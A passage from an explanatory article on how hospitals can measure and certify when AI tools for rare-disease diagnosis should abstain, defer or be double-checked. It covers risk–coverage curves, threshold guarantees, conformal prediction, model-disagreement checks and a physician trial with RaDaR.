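| 2 | 96% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 84% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 77% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 65% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 52% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 40% | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 28% | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. The average risk along the curve is 17.4%. If the tool had been more confident in all six right answers than in any wrong one, the average would have been 11.3%. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the average would be about 40%, the error rate without abstention. Abstaining more often can also increase the risk. Here, cutting coverage from 70% to 40% raises the risk from 14% to 25%, because the tool was very confident in one wrong answer.

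Comparing the accuracy of two tools at different coverage can be misleading. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

Abstaining can remove wrong answers but cannot add right ones, which limits how much it can raise accuracy. If a tool would be right in six of ten cases and answers eight, at least two of its answers must be wrong. If it would be right in a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the answered cases can be at most p/c. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, applied this limit to ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000. They gave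 eight small open language models the HPO terms of real patients, and none ranked the right disease first in more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases. Even if the best of them answered only 10% of cases, including every case it would get right, its accuracy would be 46%. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 22.4%, so the limit would not restrict its accuracy at 10% coverage. If an answer counts as right when the disease is among the first five, the limit no longer rules out 50% accuracy for four of the eight small models.

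### Where the confidence comes from

The easiest measure of a language model's confidence to compute is the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Another measure, repeated sampling, involves asking the same question several times and checking how far the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on three models and three sets of factual questions, withholding the same number of answers each time. On average, 84.6% of the answers withheld using repeated sampling were wrong, compared with 59.5% using the model's probability. The team also trained versions of the same models to abstain, using an existing method, TruthRL. These did no better than repeated sampling at choosing what to withhold (84.3%). Their remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly. This suggests improving a tool's diagnoses first and keeping the threshold for abstaining outside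 the tool, where the hospital can adjust it.

In self-verification, the model reads its own answer and estimates whether it is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares this method with two likelihood scores on multiple-choice questions. One score adds up the log-probabilities of the words in an answer, and the other averages them so that long answers are not penalised. The paper reports error rates for Qwen-7B using each method.

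| Source of confidence | Science exam, 80% coverage | Science exam, 50% coverage | Common misconceptions, 80% coverage | Common misconceptions, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged likelihood | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| Summed likelihood | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |

On the science questions at 80% coverage, self-verification cut the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%, but the summed likelihood did even better without a second pass. On the questions about misconceptions, the summed likelihood did better at both coverage levels. Part of its advantage may come from better answers, because it also chose the answers, while self-verification judged answers chosen by the averaged score. For a smaller model, TinyLlama, self-verification was harmful on the misconception questions, where it scored a right answer above a wrong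 one only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A confidence measure that works on better-known diseases can also rank answers backwards on the rarest. For one 32-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues found that right answers had a higher average word probability than wrong ones 79% of the time on less rare diseases, but only 36% of the time on ultra-rare ones. A hospital that withheld the least probable answers on ultra-rare diseases would have kept a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The model's stated confidence ranked its answers on these diseases well but was far too high, so it would have been useful for sorting cases but dangerous to treat as the probability that an answer was right.

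Tools that score a fixed list of candidates offer another measure, the gap between the first and second scores. Jiang and colleagues ran Exomiser on patients' features alone, and it ranked the right gene first in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases. Among the 10% of cases with the largest gap, the figure was 29.0%. The top score could not be used to choose cases because 228 were tied around the cut-off. The team explains that a top score can include a component shared by every candidate. Subtracting the second score removes it. In a simpler matching program the team built, for example, the score depended heavily on how many features a doctor had recorded.

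The shared part can be informative, though. In tests on scientific articles and medical terms, the gap was a poor guide to whether the list contained a right answer. A disease missing from the tool's database could cause the same problem. LIRICAL reports both likelihood ratios and probabilities, which rank the diseases identically, but the gap did slightly better than the top score with the ratios and much worse with the probabilities. The team also proved that unlabelled scores aren't enough to tell which measure will work better, so the hospital has to use confirmed cases to choose.

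### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The threshold-setting set (called a calibration set in papers) consists of the confirmed cases used to choose the confidence level above which a tool answers. Suppose a hospital will accept a selective risk of at most 5% and wants to be 95% sure of staying within it. By the exact binomial bound, the hospital needs 59 answered cases if the tool makes no errors on them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 1% limit would take 299 cases, again with no errors. For the 5% limit, one error raises the requirement to 93 cases, two to 124 and three to 153. Only answered cases count, so if the tool has 10% coverage, the hospital would need about 590 confirmed cases to get 59 answered ones.

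The number of answered cases needed grows quickly as the tool's error rate approaches the limit. On the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, Jiang and colleagues' matching program was right 81% of the time. They calculated that certifying 80% accuracy would take about 2,660 answered cases, which would require 26,600 ultra-rare patients, because a 19% error rate is hard to tell from 20%. Certifying 70% would take only about 50 answered cases. The 81% figure is doubtful because one curator account had created nearly all the patient records, and the same curator had written many of the disease profiles that the program matched them against. Under the team's strictest correction for this overlap, the figure fell to 12.3%.

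Trying several thresholds on the same cases weakens the guarantee. Suppose a tool's error rate is just above 5% at every threshold. An evaluator tries four thresholds, at which the tool answers 59, 93, 124 and 153 cases, and accepts any threshold that passes. Each has just under a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is about 11%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each has to pass at 1.25%, which takes 86 error-free cases instead of 59. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves that this works if the evaluator lists the thresholds in advance. However, the paper's algorithm tries every confidence score in the data as a threshold without dividing the 5%, so a hospital that copied it would lose the guarantee.

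*Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests and includes a remedy that often needs fewer cases. The evaluator fixes the order of the tests in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and runs each at the full 5% significance level. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) explains that the evaluator keeps loosening the threshold until one fails its test, then stops. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

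Suppose the tool makes 0, 1, 3 and 3 errors at the four thresholds. The first two pass. The third fails because only two errors are allowed in 124 cases, so the hospital uses the second. The fourth would have passed on its own, but the evaluator may not skip ahead to it. The first threshold has to be loose enough that the tool answers at least 59 cases, or the procedure will stop immediately without certifying any threshold.

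Choosing the loosest threshold that looks safe can let the error rate exceed its limit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which a published rule of this kind does so. The paper's own method keeps the error rate within the limit on average over all the threshold-setting sets a hospital might have drawn, so some hospitals could still end up with an unsafe threshold, offset by others whose thresholds were stricter than necessary. A hospital that sets its threshold once would do better with Learn then Test, which limits the chance that its own threshold is unsafe.

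Changing the tool can also invalidate the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold to limit errors to 10% on school science questions, then changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate rose to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

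Mistakes in the reference standard also affect the threshold. When the team reversed 10% of the right-or-wrong labels at random, coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%. A "likely pathogenic" label allows for almost that much error, so a 10% error limit may be very hard to certify on such diagnoses. Random mistakes at least make the threshold too cautious, but mistakes that the reference shares with the tool stay hidden and make it too loose.

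### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction produces a list of diseases and guarantees how often such lists will contain the right one. With 99 confirmed cases and a target of 90%, the usual version works like this:

1. For each confirmed case, the evaluator notes the probability that the tool gave to the right disease.
2. The evaluator sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 3%.
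3. For a new patient, the tool lists every disease to which it gives a probability of at least 3%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses, the probability the tool gives the new patient's true disease is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. A place in the first 90 puts the disease on the list, so the list has at least a 90% chance of including it. This holds even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor tool will produce long lists. Papers call the share of lists that contain the right answer "coverage", which is different from the share of cases a tool answers.

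The 90% is an average over patients, so the rate may be much lower for some of them. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) cites earlier proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that rate exactly for every individual unless it returns sets too large to be useful.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the shortest lists. A hospital might decide to accept the tool's diagnosis only when the list contains a single disease. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients get such a list, and the diagnosis is wrong for 60 of them, an error rate of 20%. If the lists for the other 700 patients miss the right disease only 40 times, 900 of the 1,000 lists still contain it, which meets the 90% guarantee. To limit errors among single diagnoses, the hospital needs a threshold certified for selective risk.

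### When the average hides the rarest diseases

Suppose a tool answers 1,000 cases, 950 of them better-known rare diseases and 50 ultra-rare. It gets 19 of the better-known cases wrong (2%) and 30 of the ultra-rare ones (60%). Its selective risk is 4.9%, within a 5% limit, although most of its ultra-rare diagnoses are wrong. If the next 1,000 answered cases include 100 ultra-rare ones and the error rate in each group stays the same, the selective risk rises to 7.8%.

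Salem and colleagues tested a similar shift. They set a single threshold for a 10% error limit on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for one model, 32% for another and 15% for a third. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it exceeded the limit in none of the trials for the first two models and 11% for the third. The team had defined difficulty by each model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials with the single threshold, compared with 2% to 7% with separate thresholds.

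Their hierarchical method sets a threshold for each group and falls back on a broader one when a group has too few cases or a question doesn't meet the group's threshold. Without any shift in difficulty, the results were:

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Trials over the limit | Coverage, hierarchical | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
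| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold should have exceeded the limit in at most 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small set used to choose the threshold, but they also picked the loosest passing threshold out of 100 without correcting for the number tried, which could explain much of it. The hierarchical method corrects for the number of groups but not for the number of thresholds. Its good results therefore seem to come from being very cautious, which makes the first model withhold nearly half of its answers.

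Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough cases in every group. With 25 confirmed cases from a new set of questions, Salem and colleagues' method could not certify any answers at a 10% limit. With 50 cases, one model answered 28% of the questions, and with 500 it answered 70%.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness and a similar remedy. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), which applies it to computer screening, reports that a single threshold included the right answer too rarely for the minority class, and that a separate threshold for each class corrected this. But as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains, a 90% target requires at least nine confirmed cases of a class. With fewer, the method has to list every possible answer. A 95% target requires 19. Most diseases in DeepRare's test collection would have too few cases for either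 target.

Evaluators can group similar diseases and set a threshold for each group, though the guarantee then covers only the group as a whole. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a guarantee on the average over classes, so a disease with two patients counts as much as one with 200. That guarantee can hold even if the tool always fails on one disease.

A class with no confirmed cases can't have a guarantee of its own. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, estimate a threshold for such classes from the model's internal weights, which show how closely a class resembles others. They tested this on 1,000 image classes after removing the cases used to set thresholds for 300 of them. The share of lists of possible answers that contained the right one rose by 5.8 percentage points for the worst of the 300 (95% interval, 0.6 to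 11.0). Real rare diseases would probably be harder, because the model had trained on plenty of examples of those 300 classes.

Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, they could not demonstrate an improvement in the worst class, even for a method that had seen the answers. A hospital with three cases of a disease might therefore have a threshold that works but be unable to confirm that it does.

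Another problem is that a hospital will certainly see diseases missing from the cases used to set the threshold. When Jiang and colleagues tested thresholds on such diseases, the error rate exceeded the limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the setting, compared with 13% to 23% when they split the cases at random. Diagnoses of patients with the same disease also tend to be right or wrong together, so the team estimated that its 939 cases of ultra-rare disease carried only as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones.

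### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, whether or not the specialist can solve the case. Learning to defer also takes into account how likely the specialist is to be right. Suppose the specialist gives the right diagnosis with probability q, and a specialist's error costs 20 as well. Referring then costs 1 + 20 × (1 − q), and the tool should answer when

p ≥ q − 0.05

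If the specialist is always right, this is the same as the 95% threshold. If the tool is 90% likely to be right and the specialist 97%, the case should go to the specialist. But if the tool is 60% likely to be right and the specialist 50%, the tool should answer, although the case would go to the specialist under Chow's rule.

An early medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses past cases with an AI confidence score, a clinician's opinion and a known answer to learn at which scores the clinician is more reliable than the AI. It doesn't need the images, so a hospital can add it to an existing AI system. On past breast-screening data from Britain, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the standard review by two readers, without missing a larger share of cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

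Breast-screening programmes have many thousands of cases with both an independent specialist opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. A rare-disease clinic may have a few dozen, enough to compare the tool and the specialist at two or three levels of confidence at most. The specialist must also have given that opinion without seeing the tool's answer.

Models can also be trained to decide for themselves when to abstain. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. A hospital could use this to let a small model on its own computers handle easy cases. On mathematics problems, one model's decisions scored 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Sampling five answers and checking their agreement scored about the same (0.78), but required producing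 full solutions first.

This result came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions and left the models' problem-solving ability almost intact. Models trained instead to copy the right decisions kept only 34% of their mathematical performance on average. An evaluator should therefore test a diagnosis tool's diagnoses again after it has been trained to defer.

### Referring cases that people cannot solve either

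A serious objection to abstention is that it sends the hardest cases to people who can't solve them either. Many rare-disease patients have already seen several specialists, and the tool may be unsure for the same reason they were. If a specialist would be right about only 20% of the declined cases and wrong about the rest, then under the rule for deferral the tool should answer whenever it is at least 15% likely to be right.

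However, this assumes that specialists always give a diagnosis. They can also leave a case open, which is usually less harmful than a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a referral carries a penalty of 1 if it solves the case and 4 if it doesn't, because of the delay, and specialists solve 20% of the declined cases. The average penalty for a referral is then 3.4, and the tool should answer when its confidence is at least 83%. The objection is a good reason to lower the threshold from 95%, but it doesn't justify answering every case.

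Abstention can also prompt someone to collect the missing information. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) describes a system that marks its confidence as low when a patient has three or fewer recorded features, each linked to more than 1,000 genes. The system can then recommend a fuller examination or a gene panel, but it still lists five possible diseases as a starting point. Zaripova and colleagues' agent asks about one feature at a time. If the patient doesn't have that feature, the agent skips all the more specific forms of it. It measures its remaining uncertainty by how evenly the probability is spread over the leading diseases.

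Better information can make a large difference, as genetic data did for DeepRare at Xinhua Hospital. Specialists who could not solve a case from the old file may solve it with a new test result.

How the tool abstains also affects what doctors do. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians worked without AI, with all of its predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones but led to more missed diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues explain that clinicians can take a missing prediction as evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease. They propose showing doctors the full list of diseases in every case and marking only the cases in which the first suggestion is reliable enough to act on.

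Even then, some patients would hardly ever get the mark. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the matching program's gap was large enough for 24.6% of patients with more than 15 recorded features but for none of the 217 with only one or two. Yet the program was right for 19.4% of those 217, not much below its 24.0% for patients with 8 to 11 features. Patients at a first appointment often have few recorded features, so a hospital that used this measure would withhold the mark mainly from people just starting to seek a diagnosis.

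## Checking an answer before the truth is known

A hospital may wait years to learn whether an AI tool's diagnosis was right, but it can look for signs of error the same day. It can run the tool again, compare the diagnosis with another model's, or examine the evidence for the diagnosis. A diagnosis can pass all of these checks and still be wrong.

### Asking the same question again

A tool should give the same diagnosis if someone reruns it, rewords the notes without changing their meaning, or lists the symptoms in a different order. If its first suggestion changes and the patient has only one disease, the hospital knows that at least one of the suggestions is wrong, even without knowing the true diagnosis.

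Models can fail this kind of test even on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every question in a family correctly on every run. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary easy questions, because the team built each family from a question that some model had already got wrong.

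A hospital without confirmed answers can check only whether a model's answers match each other, which is a much weaker test than comparing them with an answer key, as Kelly and colleagues could. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran 14 models five times each on 629 rare-disease cases, asking which of 30 specialties the patient should see first. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave its most common answer for a patient 96.5% of the time, but only 71.4% of its answers were right. At least 25% of its answers were therefore wrong even though they matched its most common answer for the patient. If each patient had only one right specialty, the inconsistencies alone would have shown that at least 3.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with the actual 28.6%.

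*The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that, for each of 52 invented cases, Gemini and ChatGPT each repeated their own diagnosis every time the case was rerun or reworded. It points out that consistency does not make a diagnosis right. Invented cases are also probably clearer than real records.

*RareCollab* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that ranks the genes most likely to explain a patient's illness, running it five times on 119 patients with known diagnoses. The system ranked the right gene first in 62% of cases. In 9.3% of cases, two runs picked at random disagreed about whether the right gene was first. They disagreed about whether it was in the top ten in only 2.0% of cases, so a rerun would rarely change whether a doctor who reviews ten genes sees the right one. However, this measure counts a case as perfectly stable if every run misses the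 right gene, even if each run ranks a different wrong gene first. A hospital without confirmed diagnoses should instead count how often the top-ranked gene changes between runs.

The check should also shuffle the order of the candidates in the input. Qi and colleagues report that in their earlier work, a language model's ranking depended on the order in which they listed the candidates.

One way to test LIRICAL is to add a term that only restates a feature already on the list. If the probability jumps, as it did in the earlier worked case, LIRICAL is counting the same evidence twice. Rerunning it on an unchanged list would be pointless, because its formula always gives the same result.

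A model's answers tend to be more accurate when it gives the same answer each time it is asked. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, put 198 graduate-level science questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight times each. The model gave the same answer all eight times on 142 questions, and 130 of those answers (91.5%) were right. On the other 56 questions, its most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. A hospital could reasonably send cases with inconsistent answers to a specialist first, but this check would not flag errors that the model repeats every time, as it did on 12 questions in this study.

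### Comparing different models

A second model may catch a mistake that the first one always makes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how unlikely the answer was according to a second model. The score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model gives to the answer's words. If the words of a two-word answer get probabilities of 50% and 2%, the geometric mean is 10% and the score is 10.

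On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the check with a second model scored a wrong answer higher than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% when using the first model's own uncertainty. The second model could be the same size as the first if it came from a different family, and how much the two differed in accuracy made no clear difference. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, the check worked better when the second model was much more accurate than the first. School arithmetic problems showed no clear trend.

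Naming one disease out of thousands is more like answering an open-ended question than choosing from four options, so a hospital probably needs a second model that is more capable than the first. Models of the same size can also differ in accuracy. In one of the most successful MMLU pairs, both models had about seven billion parameters, but the second got 72% of the questions right and the first got 56%. All the models were small by current standards, and no second model was less accurate than the first model in its pair.

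The surprise score takes little computing time because the second model only reads the answer. Having the second model produce its own answer and comparing the two worked better on all the tests, most clearly in arithmetic (0.90 compared with 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). If someone matches synonyms, this comparison also avoids penalising a correct disease name just because the second model would have used a different one. Computing time costs little compared with a geneticist's time, so the second answer is usually worth paying for in a hospital.

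Comparing the models' answers fails to catch mistakes they share. Suppose two tools each diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly. The table shows what happens when their errors are independent and when they share many of them.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, different diseases | 20 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same disease | 20 | 100 |
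| Patients on whom the tools agree | 660 | 820 |
| Share of agreed diagnoses that are right | 97% | 88% |
| First tool's errors exposed by disagreement | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Without confirmed diagnoses, the hospital would see only that agreement was 82% instead of 66%. That looks reassuring, but the check has become worse.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain how to separate shared errors from the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent tools that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in

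0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of cases. In the shared-error column the figure is 84%, which is half of the way from 68% to 100%, so the error consistency is 0.5. Independent errors would give 0. The team's own measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

They applied it to 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern. Two of the models it tested, from companies with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These models are now old, but if the trend has continued, the best current models share more of their mistakes than these did.

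Polling more models doesn't necessarily help, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority vote didn't always select its answer. Forecasting, where the truth also arrives late, has the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three well-known models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

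Using a model to grade answers doesn't avoid shared errors either. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade answers without an answer key. It passed 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51% right and the small model got 41%. A hospital that chose between two tools this way could pick the worse one because it resembled the grader.

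Models often disagree so much about rare diseases that checking for disagreement flags nearly every patient. *RareLens* found that several models together proposed an average of 26.7 different diseases per patient from first-visit information. The overlap between two models' top-five lists was 0.18, or about one or two diseases in common. A hospital could instead flag a case only when one model's first suggestion is missing from the other's top five. RareLens also learns from confirmed cases how to combine the models' answers. It ranked the right disease first in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten models had got wrong, which a majority vote could hardly do.

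Some tools are not separate from each other. DeepRare runs Exomiser on genetic data, so agreement between the two may only mean that DeepRare adopted Exomiser's output.

### Checking the evidence

A doctor can also read the sources a tool cites. In the DeepRare study, three specialists reviewed the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and its cited sources in each of 180 cases. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis, and on average 95.4% of references passed. The paper's abstract reports this figure as expert agreement with the system's "reasoning chains", although the specialists were rating references.

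A reference can meet that standard even when the diagnosis is wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare often confuses CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which looks very similar. A good article on Cornelia de Lange syndrome would be reliable and relevant to the wrong diagnosis. The physicians rejected some references because the diagnosis was wrong, but they rejected only 4.6% of references in total, while DeepRare's first suggestion is wrong in about 43% of cases on average. Unless the 180 cases were unusually easy, the physicians can't have rejected references for wrong diagnoses consistently.

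The specialists who reviewed 200 DeepRare failures attributed only ten to factual errors or misused evidence. Even a perfect check of facts and citations might therefore have flagged only about those ten.

Checking references is still useful because it catches invented sources that DeepRare's automatic link test misses, and it lets a doctor quickly see what the suggestion is based on. But a bad reference removes only one piece of support, and the diagnosis may still be right. To test the diagnosis itself, the doctor should ask whether the evidence favours it over the next disease on the list. An article saying that both diseases cause short stature doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

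Some rare-disease benchmarks use separate questions to score a model's diagnosis and its ability to verify the evidence, such as a finding in a scan. The separate scores help identify what needs fixing. A model that reads scans correctly but names the wrong disease needs better medical knowledge or more test results. If a model names the right disease but misreads the scan, it may have guessed from the patient's age and symptoms, and the same guess could be wrong for the next patient.

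### Making the tool defend its diagnosis

Sedoc and colleagues' method, prover–verifier deliberation, tests whether an answer survives questioning. Only one model, the prover, has an answer to defend, whereas in debate models argue with each other over the answer. The prover gives its answer with three to five supporting claims. Another model, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover defends that claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

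Suppose the prover diagnoses hereditary angioedema. It might claim that the patient's swelling comes without hives, that antihistamines have not helped, and that levels of the blood protein C4 are low. The verifier could ask where the record shows that antihistamines failed. Such questions can expose a weak argument even if the verifier could not have made the diagnosis itself.

On the 198 science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, 77% of answers counted as high-confidence. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. When the verifier had to make at least one challenge, 65% of answers counted as high-confidence, and 89.9% of those were right. Asking Sonnet each question eight times did slightly better on both measures, but took eight model calls instead of about six.

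Repetition and deliberation catch different errors. Sonnet had repeated 12 wrong answers eight times, and deliberation withheld 8 of them. Deliberation also withheld 27 right answers that Sonnet had repeated eight times. Of the 107 answers that passed both checks, 96.3% were right.

A failed check may reflect the verifier's limitations more than a fault in the answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro defended its answers to the smaller Flash-Lite, 90.7% of the answers that failed the check were right.

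Answers that pass can even be less likely to be right than those that don't. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, only 15.2% of the answers that passed with Sonnet and Haiku were right, compared with about 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it could partly evaluate and accepted those it could not. With the stronger pair of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.0% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest.

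The team says that this reversal can warn users, without any known answers, that a task is too hard for the verifier. But they could find the reversal only because they knew which answers were right. A hospital with no confirmed cases would see only which diagnoses the verifier had accepted.

### Testing a check on the few confirmed cases

A hospital therefore has to test a check on its own confirmed cases before relying on it. The same procedure works for reruns, second models, citation reviews and deliberation:

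1. Choose one check and write down what counts as a pass. If the evaluator tries 20 useless checks, one of them will probably look good by luck.
2. Collect confirmed cases that neither the tool nor the check has seen, and cut each file off before doctors suspected the disease.
3. Run the tool and the check on every case, then compare the diagnoses with the confirmed ones.
4. Count the right and wrong diagnoses among the passes and among the failures.
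5. See whether a cheaper signal, such as the tool's own confidence, would have caught as many errors with the same number of flags.
6. Ask a specialist to review the cases where the check and the reference standard disagree, without saying which is which.
7. Repeat the test whenever the tool or the check changes, especially if someone has trained the tool to pass the check.

Step 6 matters because some of the check's apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible.

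Suppose a hospital has 40 confirmed cases and gets these results:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Failed the check | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Of the diagnoses that passed the check, 82% were right, compared with 33% of those that failed. A useless check would do this well only about once in 400 tries, so this one almost certainly provides some information. That is enough to justify using it to decide which cases a specialist should review first.

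These results aren't enough to justify acting on a diagnosis because it passed the check. Of the 22 diagnoses that passed, 4 were wrong, which puts the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate among passes at about 37%, barely below the 40% error rate without the check. The check caught 12 of the 16 wrong diagnoses, or 75%, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 48% to 93%. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of wrong diagnoses, so a more accurate tool would need more confirmed cases. A tool that was right 90% of the time would make only about four errors in 40 cases.

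Suppose that flagging the tool's 18 least confident diagnoses would have caught 11 of the 16 errors. The check caught only one more than that, so it's worth using only if it tends to find errors that flagging by confidence misses.

Planting errors can increase the number of known errors in a small set of cases. For each of the 40 patients, the evaluator can give a second model or a citation reviewer the confirmed diagnosis once and a similar disease another time. That provides 40 known errors instead of 16. If a citation review passes both diagnoses for most patients, it can't tell them apart. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's own, so the evaluator should report results for the two kinds separately. Planting errors doesn't work for reruns, which test only the answers the tool gives.

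The confirmed cases are also likely to be easier than the unsolved ones, so a check that does well on them may still fail on the unsolved ones, as Sonnet and Haiku did when the questions became harder. The closest substitute is to test the check on cases that took doctors years to solve, using each file as it stood before the answer was known. If the check does no better than chance on those, the hospital should not use it to decide which unsolved cases to leave alone.

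## What human reviewers add and where they fail

When a case has no confirmed diagnosis, a hospital can ask specialists whether the AI tool's suggestion is right. They can answer within days, but the hospital can use their judgment in place of a confirmed diagnosis only if it knows how often such judgments are wrong. The specialists may not recognise the disease either, and they may adopt the tool's mistakes once they have seen its answer.

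### Doctors with and without RaDaR

Chen and colleagues tested whether RaDaR helps doctors diagnose rare diseases in a randomised trial. Of the 84 physicians enrolled from 28 hospitals, 76 completed it. Each physician read five written cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital that ended before the diagnosis or any test that would settle it. The physicians first diagnosed each case unaided, then tried again with help. The control group could search the internet but not use language models, while the other group had both the internet and RaDaR.

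Without help, the two groups were right in 11.5% and 13.3% of cases. Accuracy rose to 28.00% with internet search alone and 49.44% with RaDaR, a difference of 21.44 percentage points (95% interval, 11.20 to 31.68). Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

The physicians also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Among wrong diagnoses, 65.9% had a rating of 4 or 5 in the RaDaR group, compared with 27.1% in the control group. The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes overall, so it helps to convert the percentages into numbers of cases:

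| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 (28%) | 89 (49%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (20%) | 60 (33%) |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 105 (53%) | 31 (17%) |
| All cases | 200 | 180 |

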